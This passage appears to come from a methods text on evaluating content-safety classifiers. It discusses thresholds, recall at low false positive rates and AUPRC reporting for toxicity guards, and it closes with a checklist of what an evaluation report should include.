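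Precision, recall and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold measure how a deployed classifier performs. Many developers never change the default threshold, so the ranking of messages that score below it doesn't matter to them. Kang and colleagues reported recall to show how much harmful content gets through and the false positive rate to show how much harmless content a guard blocks. They found that guards at their own settings tended to miss harmful content rather than block harmless content. The OpenAI endpoint's 2024 model, for example, caught only 14.7% of their unsafe examples about messaging platforms. Lek and colleagues justify using the same threshold of 0.5 for every guard by noting that developers train guards on mixtures of data with different shares of harmful messages, so no single prevalence is the obvious one to tune for.

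Recall at a low false positive rate matters because nearly all live traffic is benign. Hu and colleagues consider even a 5% false positive rate unacceptable because it would disrupt the service for many ordinary users. In the million-message example, that rate would wrongly flag 49,950 messages a day. Precision measured on a test set where 7% or 31% of messages are harmful greatly understates this problem.

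A report on a toxicity classifier should state:

- the dataset, its release and the part used, with the number of harmful and benign messages
- the version of the classifier, the date of the test and any policy or instructions in the prompt
- how the researchers obtained a single score per message, and the software and method behind the AUPRC
- AUPRC with its chance level and a confidence interval
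- the threshold, and which data the researchers used to choose it
- the counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives at that threshold
- recall at a 1% false positive rate, and at 0.1% if there are enough benign messages to measure it
- the precision to expect at the prevalence of the intended traffic
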